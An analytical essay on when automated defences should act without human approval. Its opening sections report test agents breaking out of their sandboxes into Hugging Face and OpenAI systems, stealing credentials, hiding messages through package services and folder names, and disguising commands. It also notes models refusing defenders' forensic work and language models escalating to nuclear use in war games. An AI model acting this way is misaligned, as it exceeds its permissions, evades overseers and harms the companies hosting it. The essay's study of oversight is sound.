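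SANS, a security training organisation, recommends planting decoys such as fake passwords and fake servers. Each early probe at Hugging Face was too weak to trigger an escalation on its own. But no employee has a reason to use a fake password, so even one attempt is strong evidence of an intruder. AI agents cannot easily tell decoys from real systems, and they try far more ways in than a human attacker would. People have to place the decoys convincingly, but then a machine can safely treat any alarm from them as urgent.

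### Cutting off and rebuilding

The attack ended after Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access on Monday, about two days after the first commands ran on the company's machines. Blocking one route at a time would probably have failed. Miggo reports that when the agents lost a channel for sending data out, they rewrote network settings and fell back on programs they had put in place earlier. An experienced human attacker could have done the same, but would have stopped to look things up or take breaks. A defender who had to approve a separate response to each of the agents' moves would have fallen further behind each time.

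The delay could have done much more harm. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an employee who found that the agents had issued every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a test mode that simulates commands without carrying them out. The only customer content the agents read was five datasets that seemed connected to the hacking tests. A ransomware gang with the same access for the same weekend would have had no reason to be so careful.

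After the cut-off, people had to decide what they could still trust. The agents had left test code that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. SANS reports that the team therefore rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies instead of trying to tell the harmless code from the dangerous code. This took a lot of work, but nobody had to judge each file correctly. The staff also replaced stolen credentials and closed the two routes by which malicious datasets could run code.

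Hugging Face's AI agents did most of the reading and sorted the attack log in hours, but staff had to improvise to get them to do it. The company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, and ran it on the company's own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

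The agents had disguised much of their traffic by splitting, scrambling and compressing it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the scrambling key. Anyone who had relied on the simple search would have left the rest unrevoked, and an intruder could have used them to get back in.

Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Either goal would have led the agents to the same datasets, so the mistake probably did little harm. But a wrong guess about a hostile attacker's goal could lead defenders to protect the wrong systems.

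Even METR's investigators could not read all of their roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, the attacking agents disguised some of their commands as different ones, though only on a small scale. Someone reviewing a machine's account of an attack therefore has to consider that the machine may have made errors and that the attacker may have forged part of the record.

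### The alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI was a defender too, because its agents were also attacking the research network they ran on. Its staff received better and earlier warnings than Hugging Face's did.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages, to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

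The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it broke down on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws involved. The tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new way to leave each other messages, using folder names, and they soon exploited a different flaw to reach the internet.

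This was close to an ideal case for human review. The alarm was right, and the people who investigated it correctly identified the source, but they still made the wrong decision. Knowing that the scanning came from a hacking test may have made it look harmless, since such tests are supposed to involve hacking. Reviewers can use context to dismiss a real warning just as easily as a false one.

Stopping a harmless test would have wasted some computing time and annoyed a few researchers, whereas letting a dangerous one continue risked a break-in at another company. A rule that automatically suspended any test caught scanning the network would therefore have been worth having even if most of the tests it stopped were harmless.

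However, suspending the test in June might only have postponed the attack. The shutdown on 5 July stopped the agents, but people restarted the tests after repairing the flaws they knew about. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents at that point. Restarting the tests was probably a more important mistake than ignoring the first alarm, and a machine with authority to stop the tests would not have prevented the restart unless it also controlled when they could resume.

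OpenAI did not link its agents to Hugging Face until 20 July. It had contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert on 19 July led responders to a store of stolen credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 of the package collections used for messages. People took more than three weeks from the first alarm to understand what they were looking at, but then contained it quickly.

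### When the automatic response is the fault

So far the machines' output was mostly correct, but people acted on it too late or not at all. Automated defence can also cause damage itself.

In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a normal part of Windows XP for a virus and removed it. Affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. Several hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations and stopped treating emergency patients who didn't have serious injuries.

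Human review could well have caught this mistake, because svchost.exe runs on every Windows computer and a technician asked to approve its removal might have recognised it. But if a technician had to approve every removal, real viruses would keep running in the meantime. Testing the update on an ordinary Windows XP machine before release would have revealed the problem without slowing later responses. McAfee did test its updates, but not on the combination of software that failed.

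CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 was much more damaging. The company's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, and an error there can crash the whole computer. The update contained new rules for recognising an attack technique. One rule examined a twenty-first piece of information, but the program supplied only twenty, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, including some at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

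A human approval step would probably not have helped. A fault in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the update pass, and earlier updates of the same kind had worked, so a reviewer would have seen a routine change with a good test result. To find the mistake by reading, the reviewer would have had to compare the rules with another part of the program and count the inputs.

Installing the update on a few real computers first would have exposed the fault almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 percent would have gone without the new protection for that hour, which matters if attackers are already using the technique it targets. People have to decide how long to wait and which customers go first, since some, presumably including hospitals, would prefer to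 go later.

Everyday false alarms that cut off working systems are smaller and harder to count. Kaspersky suggests automatically blocking an account temporarily, or limiting how many requests it can make, when it causes an abnormal number of errors. Suppose a hospital changes the password of its appointment software but forgets to update one copy. That copy would produce hundreds of failed logins on four systems within ten minutes, which would look like an attack. Blocking its account everywhere could also stop the working copies. An analyst who knew about the password change would spot the mistake at once. Limiting the account's requests would slow an attacker while the analyst checked, and would do less harm than blocking it if the alarm were false.

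Rushing to repair flaws can have the same effect as a bad update. Suppose an AI system finds dozens of flaws in the hospital's software in a week, the staff rush to install the repairs, and one repair stops the medication server from working. Human review might not prevent this, because the staff may have approved every repair. For each one, they had to weigh the risk of breaking a working system against the risk of leaving a known flaw open, and finding flaws faster gives people more of these decisions to make.

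## Weapons that must act before a person can decide

A warship's crew may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire a missile, and they can't undo a strike on the wrong aircraft the way a hospital can usually undo a bad software repair.

### The time left for a decision

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. A radar 15 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 25 km away. The missile covers that distance in 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 29 seconds at 850 metres per second.

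The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar and software need 8 seconds to track and classify the missile, the interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and the ship has to destroy the missile at least 5 km away.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection until it is 5 km away | 67 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Tracking and classification | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
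| Interceptor's flight | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Left for a decision | 53 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Left if the first interception must happen at 12 km | 22 seconds | None |

In the last row, the ship must leave time to fire again in case the first interceptor misses. Against the faster missile, even an instant decision would come six seconds too late to allow a second shot. If four of the faster missiles arrived together, one person approving a single shot at each would have 2.5 seconds per missile. Houthi attacks in the Red Sea have sometimes given sailors "just seconds to make decisions", according to Fortune (2024).

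Doubling the radar's height would add less than eight seconds of warning against the faster missile. An aircraft with a radar that looks down on the sea could add minutes, which would help the crew far more than quicker thinking.

### Manual, supervised and automatic fire

Navies and armies have dealt with this problem for decades by building defences that can fire by themselves. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021) lists the automated features of 28 such systems. In a manual mode, a person picks the target and fires, perhaps with a computer's help. In a semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the shot but fires only if the operator approves, so the operator is in the loop. In an automatic mode, the computer fires unless someone stops it, so the operator is on the loop at best.

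The US Army's Patriot, which defends against aircraft and missiles, has both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it may share with friendly and civilian aircraft.

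The Army originally advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles and crews had too little time to manage each interception themselves. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident in the automatic mode, then cut operator training and let its crews become less experienced. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the likely consequences.

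### Two aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The board counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, apparently heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent a coded radio signal that the aircraft's identification system should have answered automatically, but got no reply. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board.

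The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the Tornado's identification system had a fault its crew didn't know about. It also blamed the Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which covered weapons from around the world instead of just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's descent towards its base happened to match that definition.

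The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through another battery and little idea of what else was flying nearby. A minute might have been enough for someone with a better picture of the airspace, but this crew had almost no evidence except the screen.

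After this accident, commanders wanted another check before each shot. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare to fire. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the place where the missile should have been, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

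The commanders had added a human decision, but the officer apparently didn't know or had forgotten what that decision would trigger. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks that was unfair, because the crew had done what the Army taught them and probably still believed they were shooting at a missile.

The system's error rate depends heavily on whether one counts flights or engagements. Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one for every 20,000 or so flights. But they had only nine real missiles to engage, so the two mistakes made up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent. The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control.

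The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a request for permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight. With two wrong shots for every nine right ones, a complete ban on firing would reduce harm only if shooting down a friendly aircraft were at least 4.5 times as bad as not firing at an enemy missile. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

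### The airliner the crew thought was diving

The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed about 290 people. They were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared and where Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters. Seven minutes later, the captain fired two missiles at the airliner.

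The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's recollections with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. An operator selected the airliner on his screen but left the device that reads identification signals set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. The device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, and he announced an F-14, although the airliner was sending a civilian code throughout.

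Then, in the last half-minute before the captain decided, another operator reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His own console showed it climbing steadily, and it was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. The captain couldn't have seen the mistake on the large screens he was using, because they couldn't show altitude in real time.

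Navy medical experts suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" might explain the error. Once the operator was sure he was watching an attack, he may have unconsciously made the evidence fit. The captain was also busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before firing, but made the actual decision in less than one minute.

The rear admiral who led the inquiry thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was less sure. He thought correct altitude reports would probably not have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still flying towards the ship and not answering warnings. He also pointed out that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore go further than the inquiry when they say the system had correctly identified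 the plane as a civilian airliner. Aegis had accurate measurements that were consistent with an airliner, but the crew misinterpreted them as signs of an attack.

Like Petrov's correct judgment in 1983, these accidents can't show how often people catch a machine's mistakes or add their own. Aegis also hadn't recommended firing or holding fire, so the Vincennes crew did not, strictly speaking, override it.

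The cases show why one remedy can't fix both problems. Giving the Patriot operator more control might have saved the Tornado, especially with a working link to headquarters. It wouldn't have helped the Vincennes crew, who already had control. They needed a display that clearly showed the aircraft was climbing, and an officer who checked its altitude readings.

Patriot and Aegis are also easier to investigate than newer systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, notes that they follow rules written by programmers, so engineers can trace why they fired. The Tornado inquiry could identify the definition that was too broad and recommend a narrower one. Machine-learning systems instead rely on patterns learned from examples, and they may fail without warning when conditions differ from their training.

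### Five minutes without a cease-fire

Supervision is supposed to let people stop a system after it makes a mistake. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after a Houthi attack. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had misidentified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's crew saw the interceptor turn towards them.

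Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", and word spread that the ship might be firing on its own side. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second could cover 25 km three times in that period. Nobody died, but another jet had a near miss.

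According to Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means crew members speak up when they think a decision is wrong. The Vincennes had lacked it too. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but no one else questioned its identification as an F-14. A person on the loop needs time to stop a system and colleagues who will speak up when it should be stopped.

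### What is known about the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran has produced more such accidents. On 4 December an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and US forces there. The pilot ejected and survived. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) also reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March. The Pentagon now calls such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire.

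These losses are well documented. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) also reports that US Central Command confirmed the F-16's loss. But investigators are still working on that case, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether automation played any part. It would be wrong to count these losses as failures of autonomous weapons, or as evidence that a person's approval prevents mistakes.

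The evidence on using AI to choose targets is even weaker. News reports that ARI cites describe the US military using Claude, inside a targeting system called Maven, to find targets in Iran much faster than people could. ARI adds that the campaign has had documented targeting errors, and that it is unclear whether analysts can properly assess the software's recommendations. None of this establishes how many errors came from the AI, or how many the analysts caught or introduced.

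### Drones over Ukraine

Ukraine's forces have reasons besides speed to automate. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Human vs. Machine* describes a Russian drone unit that hunts Ukrainian drone operators. One brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its operators in a week. Ukraine's defence minister wants to move operators away from the front and eventually make drones fully autonomous.

People can stay in the loop from a safe distance. In late 2025, according to the article, armed ground robots held Ukrainian positions for 45 days while people controlled them from elsewhere. But remote control needs a radio link, and both sides jam those. One answer is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone for the last part of its flight towards a target the operator has already chosen. As with the AMRAAM missile, a person starts the attack and the machine finishes it alone, so nobody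 can call it off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target in the last seconds.

Each drone with terminal guidance still needs a pilot until it locks on to its target, so the technology doesn't let one person fly a swarm. The Cipher Brief says that terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance are far more common than letting a drone select its own targets.

The Octopus interceptor drone goes further, as it is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack can lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors fire under rules people set beforehand. This is plausible, but the article gives no hit rates for Octopus with or without approval, so readers can't tell how large the difference is.

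The case for letting defences fire on slow drones without human approval depends more on the drones' numbers than their speed. Russia's propeller-driven attack drones fly at roughly 50 metres per second, so they need more than eight minutes to cover 25 km, which is enough time for a person to assess one easily. If 100 arrived within ten minutes and each took 20 seconds to approve, the work would take four people without a pause. A defender can add reviewers to handle a large attack by slow drones, up to a point, but more reviewers don't help against a single missile that leaves no time to decide.

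Ukraine also uses AI to find targets to attack. Its Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, about one every 50 seconds, and people still have to confirm them. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect that step to become a formality under pressure. They quote an Israeli user of Lavender, an AI system for selecting bombing targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like "a stamp of approval". At that pace, two people working 40-hour weeks could get through all 12,000 of Avengers' targets, while spending five minutes on each would take 25 people.

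Hill and Gerras predict that overloaded people will bundle decisions together, defer to the AI or quietly change its settings, and that each shortcut will cause trouble elsewhere in the system. The commanders who put Patriot's launchers on standby improvised similarly, though to gain control rather than save time. But when targets will stay where they are, an army can avoid the bottleneck by hiring more analysts or attacking fewer targets, so the enemy's speed isn't the reason if it chooses 20-second reviews instead.

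### What American policy allows

The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve each shot.

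Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems that operators supervise. These systems may select and engage equipment, but not people, to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that leave little time to respond or that would overwhelm the defence with numbers. Patriot and Aegis qualify when they shoot at missiles. The 2023 version also exempts supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, so the exemption no longer depends on protecting people inside.

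American officials' descriptions of the policy are easy to confuse. DiNapoli quotes a colonel responsible for defences against small drones, who said in 2021 that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". By 2024 the department's head of AI doubted that a person could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. Hill and Gerras quote a deputy defence secretary's assurance that "There is always a human responsible for the use of force". This means only that someone will answer for what happens, as the captain of a ship in automatic mode does without approving any of its shots. Hill and Gerras, however, read it as a promise to keep a human in the loop.

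In January 2026 the department published a strategy for adopting AI at what Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls "wartime speed". Because a department can rewrite its own directives, ARI wants Congress to pass a law giving an operator at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defences would be exempt.

The exemption makes sense, because five seconds is half the time available against the fast missile in the table. For other weapons, a pause would at least let an operator learn of an attack before it happened. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and the captain of the Vincennes had nearly that long for his final decision. Neither used the time well, because their information was wrong or incomplete. If a law sets only a minimum time, an operator could comply with it by looking at misleading information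 for five seconds.

DiNapoli argues that the department should adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard for AI in targeting and apply it at several stages, from development to use. This would cover problems that a person giving last-second approval would miss, such as Patriot's overly broad definition of a missile.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any participating country can block an agreement. A group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible treaty or other instrument, and governments would still have to turn a draft into binding law. A popular approach would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General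 Assembly resolution calling for more discussion, and Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

Existing air defences make it hard to write a simple ban. A treaty that required a person's approval for each shot would outlaw the automatic modes that many countries use against missiles. An exemption for every "defensive" weapon would leave governments to decide what counts as defence.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

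A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of who may limit the military's use of AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

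Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

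Both sides can say they are defending human control. Anthropic wanted to stop the military from removing people from certain decisions. The Pentagon wanted officers who answer to an elected government to decide how to use a weapon, without interference from a private company. Neither position depends on whether a person makes a defence more accurate. The case also has little to do with intercepting missiles, since firing a Patriot doesn't require a general-purpose language model. It matters more for the slower work of choosing targets, where Claude was reportedly in use and people have time to check.

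### Shooting at machines and shooting at people

Many people who oppose autonomous attacks on human beings still accept automatic defences against missiles. They can point out that a defender who waits may die, while an attacker can usually wait, and that a missile has nobody on board. Hawley distrusts Patriot's automatic mode more than most, but agrees that it is needed when too many missiles arrive for people to keep up. He warns that operators who trust the system too little could then interfere with it.

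The argument that people can't decide in time is strong for fast missiles, but it doesn't apply to all defence. A single slow drone leaves minutes for a decision. Attackers sometimes have little time as well, for instance when they must hit a rocket launcher before it fires and drives away. A government that wants more autonomy for offensive weapons can therefore describe many of their targets as time-critical.

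The argument that nobody is on board holds only if the system has classified its target correctly. The Patriot crew believed they were shooting at a missile, so a rule limiting them to firing at equipment would not have saved the Tornado. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Vincennes and Patriot cases together with the airliners that air defences shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. In each case, weapons built to protect people or territory killed people who were no threat.

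Friendly aircraft returning home also fly towards the bases that air defences protect, so it is not safe to assume that anything flying towards a defence is an attacker.

The line between defence and attack blurs further as defenders try to stop attacks earlier. Destroying an incoming drone is clearly defence. Destroying its launcher prevents the next attack, and killing its operator may prevent many more, which is presumably why Russia's drone hunters go after Ukrainian operators. An army could call all three defensive, but a suspected operator may surrender or may be a civilian carrying a radio, and the drone's speed doesn't justify attacking that person without checking.

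Whether a person must approve a particular shot should depend on how long the defender has, whether there could be people inside the target, and how many harmless aircraft are nearby. A ship alone in the open ocean might reasonably leave its defences in automatic mode, but near a busy airport it should do so only if missiles are already on their way. An air-defence battery might fire automatically at anything that moves like a ballistic missile but wait for approval before shooting at slower objects, which could be aircraft.

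Even that rule would not have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, because the false target looked like a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board recommended setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. If the jet had been in a corridor well away from anywhere a Patriot might fire, the interceptor would probably have hit nothing.

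## Crises in which slowness protects both sides

Two governments in a crisis may both want to avoid a war. If their automated forces start reacting to each other, a delay can help both sides by giving people time to find out what happened. When a hospital or a warship is under attack, by contrast, a delay helps the attacker by giving them more time to do harm.

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. One boat loses its satellite signal and drifts towards the other fleet, whose software jams it. The first navy's software treats jamming as the usual start of an attack and disables a radar. The second navy's software then sinks a boat. Officers on each side approved these rules beforehand, and each rule looks reasonable alone. The exchange takes less than a minute and ends before either defence minister hears about it.

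### When each response is bigger than the last

A simple model shows when such an exchange dies out. Suppose the first incident has size 1 and each response is k times as forceful as the one before. The nth response then has size kⁿ.

| k | 10th response | 30th response | Total if nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 237 | No limit |
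| 1.5 | 58 | About 192,000 | No limit |

If k is below 1, the responses shrink and the total, including the first incident, never exceeds 1/(1 − k). If k is above 1, the responses grow until one side runs out of weapons or somebody intervenes.

k can exceed 1 even if neither side wants a war. Suppose each navy intends to inflict only as much damage as it has suffered, but overestimates that damage by 20 percent. Then k is 1.2.

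If the two sides respond differently, the exchange fades when their two values multiply to less than 1. For example, if one navy answers with 1.5 times the force it received and the other with 0.6 times, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 0.9. One restrained side can therefore end the exchange, but only if it accepts hitting back less hard than it was hit each time.

Slower responses don't change whether the exchange grows, but they give people time to step in. With k at 1.2 and a response every ten seconds, the thirtieth response comes after five minutes and is 237 times the size of the first incident. With one response a day, the ministers would have a month to intervene before the exchange reached that size.

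A pause alone doesn't change k either. If both navies' software freezes for an hour after the tenth response and restarts with the same rules, the eleventh arrives an hour late and is still larger than the tenth. The pause helps if people use it to change the rules, for example by cutting k to 0.7 after learning that the first boat had only lost its signal. The sixth response after the pause would then be smaller than the original incident.

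No single value of k describes a real crisis. Leaders may become more careful or more desperate as the danger grows, and nobody can say precisely how many disabled radars are as serious as one sunken boat.

A war that automated forces start or escalate faster than people can follow is often called a "flash war". Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, used the term in an article on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS (2018). The term comes from "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading helped to cause.

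### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the market for the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling that day, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through.

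High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the selling for nine minutes, then sold aggressively for the next three. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The fast traders mostly traded contracts with each other for another minute and a half because few other buyers were left.

Without those traders, the program's sales under the 9 percent rule could not have kept triggering larger sales. Each contract the fund sold had to lead to more than about 11 trades in the same minute for the program to sell more than one contract in the next, which is the point where k passes 1. But computers trading with one another can produce a lot of volume. Regulators found that in one 14-second stretch the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

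The E-Mini lost more than 5 percent in under five minutes. At one point, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, on the day.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund's program, the original cause of the fall, kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The pause therefore worked by changing how everyone else reacted to the program's selling, which is what a lower k means.

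The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, which ultimately led to the recovery across the stock market. The company has an interest in saying so, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. But the timing is consistent with its account, and so are events in markets that had no pause. Trading in individual shares continued, and a second shortage of buyers began there at about the time of the pause. Some shares sold for a penny before prices returned to normal at around three o'clock.

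Regulators extended the idea to those shares within weeks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the rule they approved that June, a type known as a circuit breaker. It required all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

The crash is better evidence that pauses help than that human judgement does. A computer halted trading at the exchange that afternoon by applying a rule people had set in advance. The five-second pause was also too short for people to think much. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that human intervention made the crash worse, because investors sold parts of their portfolios as prices fell.

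### Nobody can halt both armies

An exchange can halt all its traders at once, and none can keep trading in secret, but two navies have no such authority above them. If one pauses, it has to trust that the other has paused too, and the side that is ahead or has more weapons ready may prefer to continue. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre asked, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?", and said there were no good answers yet.

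When a share's price falls far below its value, somebody usually buys it, which pushes the price back up. Damage in a war is more likely to provoke retaliation. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most absurd trades of 6 May afterwards, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

Much of war is still slower than trading. Share prices can move as fast as computers can trade, but a fleet has to sail, and a missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law underestimates this difference when it concludes that if a tightly regulated market can have a flash crash, a flash war could break out even faster on a battlefield. A flash war is most plausible where weapons act almost as quickly as the software that directs them, such as in cyber attacks, radio jamming and close-range drone fights. It could still spread beyond these if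 leaders find their satellites blinded and assume that missiles will come next.

No flash war is known to have happened, so the case for expecting one rests on the arithmetic, the comparison with markets, and experiments in which AI systems play war games.

### Language models in charge of a crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, describes the best-known early experiment, which put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models tested are now several generations old.

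*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a strategy scholar at King's College London, used newer models and a more elaborate game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of different models met six times, and each model also played itself once.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose its action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, so neither could wait to see what the other did. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or a misunderstood order, and told only that model.

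In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the other's homeland. The models differed in how far they escalated.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
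| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, though the last column makes it look the most dangerous. Both times it reached all-out war, it had chosen something less extreme, and the game's accident rule escalated that choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender, and the AI models never chose any of them. In terms of the simple model, k was rarely below 1 for long.

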